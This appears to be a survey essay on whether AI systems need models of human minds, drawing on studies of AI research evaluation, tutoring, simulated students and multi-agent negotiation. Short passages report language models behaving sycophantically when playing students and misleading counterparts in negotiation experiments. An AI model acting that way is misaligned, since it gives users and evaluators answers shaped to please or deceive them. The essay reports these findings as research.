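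In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This task is closer to real research than choosing between proposals, and the agents couldn't have found the answers in their training data. But the study covers only two projects, and the judges were people with their own views on how to answer the questions.

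Neither test separates a model's ability to judge research from its knowledge of the experts. Researchers could carry out both proposals in each pair and measure the results. A model that agreed with the measurements more often than with the experts would be judging the research. Researchers could also give a model each expert's past reviews. If the model then agreed with that expert more often but didn't get better at predicting which projects succeed, it would have learned about the expert and not about research.

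### Explaining results to readers

A computer can verify a proof that people struggle to read. One of OpenAI's 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, which a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told Aaronson that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help." When she asked OpenAI's model Astra about one component of the proof, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper.

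Astra's answer suggests that a model can supply what a reader lacks when asked. The original paper may be hard to read because the system that wrote it modeled its readers poorly, or because nothing in its task rewarded clarity. DeepSeek had a similar problem with R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to follow and mixed languages. For the next version, the company added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

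The 3SUM paper shows what people add when they rewrite an AI's proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand the algorithm they received from Anthropic, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude had also found its own way to connect 3SUM to the problem the algorithm solves, but they replaced it with known reductions, which were sufficient and tied the result more closely to earlier work. Lean would accept either version, so choosing between them takes a model of what readers know. Specialists already know the published reductions and can go straight to what is new.

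Claude helped the authors with writing, figures and checking details. After they had finished, an Anthropic model certified the main results in Lean. The authors took responsibility for whether readers could follow the proof, but AI's role in the writing and checking means the work was not simply split between a machine that found the proof and people who explained it.

Nine days after that paper appeared, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a version with weaker bounds. They didn't try to get the best exponents because they wanted a simple argument. Their method computes selected entries in the product of two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). In the basic step, each entry is the sum of six smaller products that it shares with other entries, minus one that it doesn't share. The savings come from this sharing, which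 they explain with a worked identity and a diagram of a small case. A system rewarded only for faster algorithms would have no reason to write such a paper, since the algorithm in it is slower.

Other results have followed the same pattern. Computational Complexity recommends starting with Ryan O'Donnell's simplified account of the exponential-time refutation instead of OpenAI's paper, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a still simpler proof a month after the first proof. Karingula and Lovett had AI agents explore possible simplifications, so this work isn't limited to people. But mathematicians supervised the agents and could judge whether the result was clearer, which Lean cannot test.

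### When people are the subject

Results in psychology and the other social sciences depend on what people think. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments measured 476 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions, in 105,165 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 the experiments' materials, had it simulate how various Americans would respond, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

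The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the results was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which it could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90, so memory does not explain its success. A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effect sizes were right, since it would be 1 even if every prediction were twice the actual effect.

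The participants' answers determine whether a prediction was right and, as in the protein contest, no expert has to approve it. But the predictions are about people, and a system that knew nothing about people would have no basis for them. GPT-4 needed a model of people, though not necessarily of their minds, because patterns in how groups respond might have been enough.

A system that doesn't model human minds could still do part of the work. A statistics program can calculate a message's effect from participants' answers without modeling why the message worked. But first, someone has to write a message that participants will understand and questions that they will interpret as intended.

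## Tutoring

A lesson, unlike a mathematical proof, works only if it changes what someone knows. A tutor therefore seems to need a model of the pupil's mind, called a learner model, though this can be as simple as a single number. Much of what good tutors do, such as explaining clearly and marking exercises promptly, would help almost any pupil.

### One number per skill

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, is about the thinnest learner model that is still useful. For each skill, such as adding fractions, it stores *p*, the probability that the pupil has mastered the skill. It also uses three fixed numbers:

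- *s* (slip) is the chance that a pupil who has mastered the skill answers wrongly.
- *g* (guess) is the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it answers correctly.
- *t* (learning rate) is the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it does so while working on one exercise.

After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of mastery:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

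The pupil may also have learned something from the exercise, so the program then raises the probability to *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*.

Suppose the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill (*p*) is 0.4, the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery (*s*) is 0.1, and the chance of a correct guess without mastery (*g*) is 0.2. Out of 100 such pupils, 40 have mastered the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. Of the other 60, 12 guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 correct answers come from pupils with the skill, and a correct answer raises *p* to 0.75. A learning rate of 0.1 then raises it to 0.775. A wrong answer would have lowered *p* to about 0.08, or 0.17 after allowing for learning. A tutor that moves on once *p* reaches 0.95 would do so after three correct answers in a row.

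The program does not represent what the pupil is thinking. The same arithmetic could estimate whether a machine has an intermittent fault. If developers allowed only approved classes of mind model, as Yudkowsky proposed, the program's model of the pupil would be easy to approve.

Counting only first attempts can also make beginning programmers appear to learn nothing. Chung, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that beginners rarely write a correct program on the first attempt, often because of a typing or punctuation error.

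### Why an answer is wrong

Knowledge tracing records that a pupil got something wrong, but not why. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who thinks that 7<sup>2</sup> is 14. A human tutor concluded that the pupil confuses squaring with doubling, while the researchers' AI system concluded that the pupil multiplies the base by the exponent. Both mistakes produce 14, but asking for 7<sup>3</sup> could help distinguish them. A pupil who multiplies the base by the exponent would say 21, while one who only confuses squaring with doubling has no particular reason to.

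In the recorded conversation, the tutor never asked what the pupil thought the small 2 in 7² meant. The tutor explained that 7 squared means 7 times 7, the pupil answered 49, and the tutor said well done and goodbye. The pupil ended with the right answer but may still have believed that a small 2 means "double it".

Diagnosing students' misconceptions is hard to automate partly because there are so many possible ones. Mitton and colleagues used 922 conversations from an online tutoring platform, which human tutors had labeled with 546 different misconceptions, most of them used only once. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, each conversation with the full list and asked it to rank the ten most likely misconceptions. It ranked the correct one first less often than a program that looked for shared keywords.

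Breaking the task into steps worked better. A language model first described the misconception in its own words, a search program found similar entries on the list, and a language model ranked them. The best results came from a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, that the researchers had trained on some of the conversations. Part of Claude's difficulty was therefore probably the long list. Requiring an exact label also marks some reasonable diagnoses wrong, such as the system's diagnosis of the 7<sup>2</sup> mistake, which differs from the tutor's.

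Teachers have reason to ask pupils to show their work, because a final answer often doesn't reveal where the reasoning went wrong. To solve 2(*x* + 3) = 10, for example, some pupils multiply only the first term in the parentheses by 2, get 2*x* + 3 = 10, and conclude that *x* is 3.5 instead of 2. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), small language models learned to reproduce such mistakes when their training examples included each step of the faulty solution. When the examples included only wrong final answers, the models didn't learn the mistakes, however many examples they got.

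### The graph teaching task

If the lesson is simple enough, researchers can measure exactly how much a model of the learner helps a teacher. Harootonian and colleagues gave language models a task in which a learner travels down a map from a starting point to one of several endpoints, collecting points at each stop. The learner knows only some of the paths and takes the best route among them. The teacher sees the whole map and the learner's route, and may reveal one path.

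The best possible teacher, which Harootonian and colleagues call Bayes-optimal, works out what the learner probably knows. Let *K* be a set of paths the learner might know, and *V*(*K*) the most points the learner can earn by using only those paths. The value of revealing path *x* is then

*U*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*K* | route) [*V*(*K* with *x* added) − *V*(*K*)], summing over the possible sets *K*.

The teacher finds *P*(*K* | route) by reasoning backward from the learner's choice. If a learner who knew the paths in *K* would have taken a better route, the teacher can rule out that set.

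In a small invented map, the learner can go from the start to A or B, from A to C or D, and from B to E. A and C are worth 1 point each, B and E are worth 3 each, and D is worth 4.

| Route | Points |
|---|---|
| Start, A, C | 2 |
| Start, A, D | 5 |
| Start, B, E | 6 |

The learner goes through A to C and earns 2 points. A learner who knew the path from A to D would have taken it, so this learner doesn't know it, and revealing it is certain to add 3 points. The learner may know one of the two paths on the route through B, or neither, but can't know both. If these three possibilities are equally likely, revealing the path from B to E has a one in three chance of adding 4 points, because it helps only if the learner already knows how to reach B. The average gain is 1.33 points, so the Bayes-optimal teacher reveals the path from A to D.

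Harootonian and colleagues compared the Bayes-optimal teacher with methods that ignore the learner. One of these, the reward heuristic, adds up the points at the two ends of each path and reveals the path with the highest total. On the invented map it picks B to E, with 6 points against 5 for A to D. Two other methods value each path by the routes that use it, and they also choose a path on the route through B. All three methods gain 1.33 points on average, or 44 percent of the Bayes-optimal teacher's gain, so modeling the learner adds 1.67 points.

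It might be worth nothing on a different map. For example, if B and E were worth only 2 points each, the reward heuristic would also pick A to D.

Harootonian and colleagues score real teachers the same way, as a share of the best possible gain. They plot the rival strategies' scores as lines on a chart but don't give figures. The teachers' scores formed two clusters, a higher one for those who seemed to reason about the learner and a lower one for those who relied on simple rules, so ignoring the learner does lower a teacher's score on these maps. The original study of human teachers, *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, also found that people switch between the two approaches depending on the maps they get.

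Most of the 12 language models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, and that teacher's formula explained most models' choices better than any rival formula. A few, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, showed more of a mixture, as people do. A model could still have learned a shortcut for turning routes and rewards into good advice, so Harootonian and colleagues suggest testing models on maps where shortcuts fail and with learners who behave unusually.

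In a second experiment, the models had to mark three paths the learner probably didn't know before choosing one to reveal. This exercise improves people's teaching, even after they stop doing it. The models marked sensible paths but did not reliably teach better afterward, and some taught worse. Tests with stories show a similar gap between recognizing a mental state and using it. The result may also have a simpler explanation, since models already close to the best possible score have little room to improve.

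The task is easier for the teacher than real tutoring in one respect, because its learner may not know about a path but never believes in one that doesn't exist. A real pupil can hold false beliefs, such as that 7<sup>2</sup> is 14.

### Teachers who know their pupils' mistakes

The best evidence on misconceptions in real classrooms comes from human teachers. In *Understanding Misconceptions* (American Federation of Teachers), science education researchers Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert describe giving 20 multiple-choice science questions to 181 middle school teachers and their 9,556 students. They also asked the teachers to predict the most common wrong answer to each question.

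One question was about what happens to the wax when a candle burns. Only 17 percent of students correctly said it turns into invisible gases, while 59 percent said it melts and drips to the bottom of the holder. On 12 of the 20 questions, a single mistake like this accounted for at least half of the wrong answers. Teachers answered about 83 percent of those 12 questions correctly but predicted the most common mistake on only 43 percent.

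On questions with no dominant mistake, students improved more over the year if their teacher knew the right answer. On questions with a dominant mistake, they improved more only if their teacher could also predict the mistake. Even then, gains on these questions were not significant for students who did badly on a few reading and math questions in the same test.

Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers’ Subject Matter Knowledge*, found a similar pattern among 2,749 biology students. Students whose teachers could predict the common mistake tended to do better than those whose teachers only knew the answer, especially on questions where one wrong answer was very popular.

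Neither study assigned teachers at random, so teachers who know their students' mistakes may also be better in other ways. But the middle school study compared teachers question by question, and knowing the common mistakes about electric circuits had little to do with how well a teacher taught chemical reactions. If the results reflected only good teaching in general, the advantage should have carried over between topics.

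These teachers had to predict what students in general would get wrong, not what a particular student believed. This knowledge fits in a table of common mistakes and explanations that address them. A tutoring program could use the table without inferring anything about individual students, for instance by discussing the dripping wax in every lesson on combustion. To give each explanation only to the students who need it, the program would have to work out who holds which misconception.

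### Whether tutors use what they infer

An AI tutor may model a pupil accurately but still teach them as it would teach anyone else. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Only 20 of the studies included an explicit learner model, but 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next.

Using a learner model in this sense means only that the tutor is designed to connect the learner's state to its teaching. Adak and colleagues want researchers to check that a different learner state actually leads to different teaching. The results they cite from such checks are discouraging. Borchers and Shou found in 2025 that language models adapted only slightly to pupils' errors or to information about the skills involved. In another study, AI Spanish tutors told to stay at a learner's level drifted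 from it as the conversation went on.

Evidence that the teaching works is scarcer still. Ten of the 88 studies measured how much people learned, and one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others never set out to measure learning, but of the 34 studies that reported some result for the learner or the task, 24 did not measure it.

Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested artificial teachers with simulated rather than human learners. The learners were more efficient when the teacher modeled them than when it did not, and the advantage grew as the teacher's model became more accurate.

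### Simulated students

Developers often test AI tutors on language models that play the part of a student. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether these simulated students respond to feedback as a student with a real misconception might. Suppose a student calculates 82 − 25 and gets 63, having subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The student might then receive one of three kinds of feedback:

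- targeted feedback, which explains borrowing
- misaligned feedback, which addresses a different mistake
- generic feedback, which says only that the answer is wrong

Do and colleagues argue that a faithfully simulated student should switch to the right answer after targeted feedback, but usually not after the other two kinds. Their score is the share of simulated students who switch after targeted feedback minus the average share who switch after the other two. It would be 1 if every student switched after targeted feedback and none switched after the others.

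The seven models tested scored close to 0. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96 percent of the time after targeted feedback, 94 percent after misaligned feedback and 93 percent after generic feedback. The models best at solving the problems were generally the least selective. They apparently responded to any criticism by ceasing to play the student and working out the answer. Even after explaining the mistaken reasoning convincingly, a model abandoned it at the first correction.

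The ideal is somewhat too strict, because real pupils sometimes find their own mistake when told to try again. Do and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also gave the models only the wrong answer, not the misconception behind it. Still, 94 percent is a high share of students to be corrected by an explanation of someone else's mistake.

A tutor that correctly diagnoses such a simulated student scores hardly any higher than one that guesses. Tests with simulated students can therefore make a learner model look nearly worthless even if it would help real pupils a good deal. Training on examples of students who change their minds only for the right reason reduces the problem. After this training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, gained 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions.

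### What the trials measured

Several randomized trials have found that people learn well from AI tutors. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared a custom AI tutor with a class in which college students worked on problems and got feedback from an instructor. Students learned significantly more from the tutor, in less time. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported that students learned more than twice as much from the tutor.

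According to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, Kestin gave the tutor the activities and his prepared feedback notes from his own physics class. It also had instructions to let students try a problem before revealing the answer. So an experienced teacher had already decided what to teach and what to say about it. The tutor could also respond to what each student wrote, but the trial compared the tutor as a whole with a class, so it can't show how much those responses contributed.

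Other trials have the same limitation. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two in which AI improved results in live math tutoring by chat. In one, with 165 students aged 13 to 15, human tutors checked every message from Google's LearnLM and could edit it before the student saw it, which let them correct any misjudgment of the student.

In surgical training, a tutor may need to know little about what the trainee believes, because it can comment on what the trainee's hands do. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials with 281 participants. In one trial, trainees performed better with an AI tutor than with a human expert, while another found no significant difference.

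Chung and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the learner model. They ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei and analyzed results for 770 students. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers to students who hadn't made an effort. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem to suit the student.

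The algorithm describes a student's progress in each part of the course with three numbers: the starting level, the highest level the student could reach, and the speed of learning. It tracks many possible combinations of these numbers and gives more weight to those that fit the student's behavior. A language model supplies much of the evidence by judging how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the chats with the tutor were. Asking what a line of code means counts for more than asking for the answer. The algorithm then simulates many possible series of problems and assigns the first problem from the series with the best predicted result.

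On a written exam without AI, students who had the personalized order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate this gain with six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice what they measured.

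The learner model doesn't seem to have worked by correcting misunderstandings, since it doesn't represent misconceptions. Students in both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but those who got them in a personalized order spent more time and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for essentially all of the gain. Chung and colleagues warn that effort was not assigned at random, so something else may have raised both effort and scores. The personalized problems were also harder on average. The researchers doubt this explains the gain, but their evidence comes from a pilot study with only 28 students.

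A much simpler rule might have worked as well. The trial compared the algorithm with a fixed order of problems. It did not test a program that assigns a harder problem after each quick success and an easier one after a long struggle, which would respond to the student's performance without estimating anything about the student. Another useful comparison would be to give some students the series of problems that the algorithm had chosen for a classmate, so that they got the same mix of difficulties without it being chosen for them.

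This learner model therefore added 0.15 standard deviations to a course that already had explanations, exercises, immediate marking and a chatbot. The figure leaves out some of what understanding a student might contribute, because the chatbot could still adapt to what students told it. It also doesn't measure the benefit of diagnosing individual misconceptions, which the results from human teachers suggest could matter in subjects where most pupils start with the same wrong idea.

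Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from the personalized order, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing, though chance may account for part of the difference. Chung and colleagues suggest that a fixed order is usually designed for the typical student and can't adjust to those who learn faster or slower.

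## Negotiation and cooperation

Whether understanding the other side matters more in bargaining than in teaching depends on the game. It may matter more because people who bargain want partly different things and may hide what they would settle for, while a tutor and a pupil usually want the same outcome. But in some contests, a player can be safe against every opponent without knowing anything about them.

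### Contests that need no opponent model

A game is zero-sum if whatever one side wins, the other loses. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in a finite two-player game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average winnings when she uses strategy *x* and her opponent uses strategy *y*, where a strategy may include choosing moves at random. Then

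max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the middle is the lowest result her opponent can hold her to. Because the two are equal, a player who uses her best strategy gets at least *v* on average, whoever she faces. When both players use their best strategies, those strategies form an equilibrium.

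In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each throw with probability one third. An opponent who knows a player is doing this still can't beat her on average, but she won't beat anyone on average either. Suppose her opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If she always throws paper, she wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game. So a model of the opponent helps even here, though a tally of past throws is enough. Exploiting the opponent's pattern is risky, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors.

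A program can find equilibrium strategies by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit this for the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker. They write that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

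The guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. Driving on either side of the road works as long as everyone picks the same side. An agent that learned to drive among copies of itself might settle on the left and then cause an accident where people drive on the right. More practice with its copies wouldn't help, because the rules of the game don't favor either side. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of language, since agents that had to invent a way of communicating would almost certainly not invent English.

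To drive in Texas, the agent needs to know a fact about people there. Any system that has learned this fact has a human model in the broad sense, but it doesn't have to represent what any driver believes.

### A bargain over two issues

In a negotiation, it also helps to know what a particular person wants. Suppose a publisher and a translator are negotiating a deadline and a fee. The publisher values an early deadline at 80 points and a low fee at 20. The translator values a high fee at 70 points and a late deadline at 30. Meeting halfway on an issue gives each side half of its points for that issue.

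| Deal | Publisher | Translator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Early deadline, high fee | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Late deadline, low fee | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Early deadline, fee halfway | 90 | 35 | 125 |

If each side assumes that the other cares equally about both issues, meeting halfway looks fair, and they get 50 points each. Trading the deadline for the fee is better for both, but a trade in the wrong direction, with a late deadline and a low fee, is worse for both than the compromise. So to trade well, they have to know who cares more about which issue, and this knowledge is worth 50 points to the pair.

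The publisher could also use what it knows to take more for itself. If it learns that the translator would accept any deal worth at least 35 points, it can insist on the early deadline and meet the translator only halfway on the fee. Compared with the best trade, the publisher gains 10 points and the translator loses 35. Economists call a deal Pareto-optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Both deals with the early deadline are Pareto-optimal, but they divide the gains very differently.

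If both gave their points to a program they trusted, it could compute the best trade by arithmetic, without either modeling the other. But each would have a reason to exaggerate, and most negotiators have no such program.

### Diplomacy with and without human examples

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players give their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, so players often advance by helping each other. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

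Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. For the seven-player game, they tested it with agents that had learned from human games. One of those agents did extremely badly when playing against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA playing against six of those agents also did worse than its opponents.

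The two-player version has the same map and nearly the same rules, so their complexity doesn't explain why DORA did badly in the full game. The full game is still zero-sum, since the players divide a fixed total. But with seven players, two can gain together at the others' expense, and von Neumann's guarantee no longer applies. DORA had apparently learned a workable way for seven players to treat each other that differed from the one people had settled on.

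The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, learned from people as well as from self-play. It first learned to imitate human players, which gave it a probability τ(*a*) that a person would choose move *a* in a given position. When it plans, it assumes that each player tries to maximize

*u*(π) − λ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ),

where π is the set of probabilities with which the player chooses its moves, *u*(π) is its expected score, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far π departs from human habits. Once the planning has settled, such a player chooses move *a* with a probability proportional to τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score after that move.

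A higher λ gives more weight to habit. Suppose people choose a cautious move 90 percent of the time and a bold one 10 percent of the time, and the bold move is worth one point more. A player chooses the bold move about 23 percent of the time with λ at 1, and about 94 percent of the time with λ at 0.2. Diplodocus plans as though λ varied among the players, with some staying close to human habits, but uses a low value for its own moves. It therefore looks for strong replies to opponents who play somewhat like people.

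Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI player and six anonymous people. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. The human model had to stay in place throughout training, because an agent that started from human examples and then relied on self-play drifted away from strategies that work with people.

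Human data seems to make a large difference in this game, although the training method also changed in other ways between the two studies, which could account for some of the difference. The human model in Diplodocus gives the probability of each move in a position, but does not represent what players believe or want. It therefore models people only in the least demanding sense, as a set of regularities in their behavior.

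### Practice partners in the kitchen

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as possible in a limited time. The players have the same goal and no reason to hide information from each other, but they have to avoid getting in each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) uses a simplified version of the game to compare agents trained with copies of themselves and agents trained to work with a simple model of human play.

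The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than the agents designed for it. That comparison favors the agents designed for that partner, so the test with real people is more informative. It showed the same pattern, but less strongly. In a separate experiment, a planning program benefited from a model of people only when it was the exact model that controlled its partner, so a slightly wrong model may help little.

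Two years later, Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that artificial partners can replace a model of human play if they vary enough. They trained several agents by self-play from different random starting points and saved copies at various stages of training, so the group included weak players as well as strong ones. A new agent then learned to work with all of them. With people it had never played with, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play alone or with a model of human play, and people also preferred it.

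The agent in this experiment trains without human data, but it still has to respond to its partner. After practicing with both slow and fast cooks, it may have learned to tell them apart by their movements. Carroll and colleagues also thought their best agents benefited from adapting to the person. A system could therefore learn to adjust to a partner's behavior without learning from people, at least in a small kitchen.

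The human models in these comparisons may also have been poor. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how the two cooks divided the deliveries and the filling of the pots in games played by people and in games played by models trained on human play. The models didn't cover the full range of human play. An agent trained with such a model might never meet a partner who insists on making every delivery. To get more varied partners, the researchers gave artificial cooks unusual preferences, for instance by adding or subtracting 5 points of reward for picking up an onion.

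In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent called CoMeDi learned from partners whose ways of sharing the work fit badly together. People scored higher on average with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner (3.25), although the difference was barely statistically significant. An analysis of their games showed that people followed several conventions, so an agent that knew only the most common one would often have been a poor partner.

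Researchers have since begun to combine the two sources of practice. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a system that generates new partners and can learn from both artificial cooks and a small amount of human play. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) tests agents with 40 people in two complex kitchens. In one kitchen, the cooks can make either of two dishes, so a good partner has to notice which one the other has started.

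Artificial partners would probably not be enough outside simple games. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues noted that methods without human data had not matched people in large cooperative environments. A few dozen artificial cooks may cover most ways of sharing a small kitchen, but agents that invent their own signals will not develop English by chance.

### Deals between language models

Language models have learned from much human writing about bargaining, so they know the conventions. They may still fail to find out what the other side wants, or fail to use what they learn.

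In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations between language models over job offers and supply contracts. Each deal had five issues with five settings each, for 3,125 possible packages, and each side had a secret table of points. The two sides could trade concessions on two of the issues, as with the translator's fee and deadline. On another issue, both sides wanted the same thing and only had to notice it.

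The models reached a deal in 96.2 percent of the negotiations, but the average deal lost 20.5 percent of the joint value available. A package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1 percent. In 76.6 percent of the deals, the models missed the best setting on the issue where they wanted the same thing, about as often as a random choice would. Human negotiators also tend to assume a conflict where there is none. Deception explains little of the loss, which was 19.5 percent when the models had to be honest about their priorities and 21.6 percent when they could mislead each other.

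Li and colleagues tested how well a model could identify a negotiator's top priority from finished transcripts. When the model took the place of the other negotiator, it was right 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It then read the transcripts as an outsider with interests of its own, and was right 66.6 percent of the time when those interests matched the negotiator's and 51.6 percent when they were reversed. Since the transcripts were identical, the model was partly attributing its own interests to the negotiator. Reversing its interests did little harm compared with the ordinary outsider version, in which it scored 53.8 percent, so this tendency mostly added correct answers that didn't come from understanding the negotiator.

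The 20.5 percent loss may not all come from a lack of mind-modeling, because a negotiator who knew the other side's priorities could still bargain badly. The loss was 20.0 percent of the joint value in deals where the models had understood each other better, and 21.3 percent in the rest. This difference is small, and Li and colleagues measured understanding only after the negotiations. They suggest revealing the other side's priorities beforehand to see whether the deals improve.

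Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 language model, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, color and warranty. One side, both or neither received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with 100 negotiations in each condition. The results use a scale on which 0 is the point where a side would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

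| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. There is no sign that it helped the seller, whose average fell from 0.446 to 0.402. Deals also fell through more often, though both changes could be chance. The averages may leave out failed negotiations, as they do in the study's other experiment. If so, counting each failure as 0 for both sides would make this the worst condition for the pair, with a total of about 0.87 compared with 0.95 when neither side was informed.

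The standard formula for the value of information never gives a negative number, because it assumes the decision-maker makes the best use of the information, which these models did not do. Their written reasoning shows they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. Sellers then moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. For example, they gave up their preferred model or interior without getting a higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much price mattered to them.

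Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. Among informed negotiators, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent and didn't make the deals more efficient. The information itself helped the pair somewhat, since informed negotiators reached deals that were closer to Pareto-optimal. It may have increased only the pair's total gain because the models are better at accommodating than at bargaining.

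### Estimates that a program can use

Knowledge of the other parties helped more in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026). Six copies of GPT-4.1 played parties with different interests in the construction of a sports facility. Only three of 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. When the models simply negotiated, all six agreed in 37 percent of 500 runs.

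Konishi and colleagues then gave the negotiators explicit estimates of the others' preferences. In their method, a program starts with many hypotheses about what a party wants. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of hypotheses that fit the party's offer and statements. A language model first turns each statement into a simple form, such as "prefers option 1 to option 2". They compared this method with a program that uses only the offers and with a language model that estimates the preferences directly.

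| Source of the estimates | All six agree, only the leader has estimates | All six agree, everyone has estimates | Error in the leader's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program using offers and statements | 46% | 62% | 159 |
| Program using offers only | 45% | 56% | 189 |
| Language model guessing directly | 40% | 32% | 163 |

An explicit opponent model raised the rate of full agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The program that ignores everything the parties say achieved 19 of those points, and it is about as simple as the learner models that track a pupil's skills.

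More accurate estimates didn't always lead to more agreements. The language model's direct guesses were closer to the truth than the estimates from the program that used only offers, but negotiators reached agreement much less often when they all relied on the model's guesses. The table gives accuracy only for the leader, so the other negotiators' guesses may have been worse. Or a steadily updated estimate may be easier to act on than a new guess each round. The full method assumes that the parties mean what they say, which is a strong assumption in a negotiation.

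### Predicting the next move

If current models bargain badly even when they know what the other side wants, training may help. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SocialRL, a method for training small language models in six games, including dividing camping supplies, agreeing on a job contract and haggling over secondhand goods. The model plays many games and receives a reward based only on how good the final deal is for its side.

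Separate versions of Qwen3-4B, each trained on one game, averaged 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.389 before training. This matched GPT-5.1, a far larger model, though GPT-5.5 scored 0.708. In one example, the model was buying an item listed at $275, with a target price of $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained one opened at $150, rejected an offer of $250 and paid $190.

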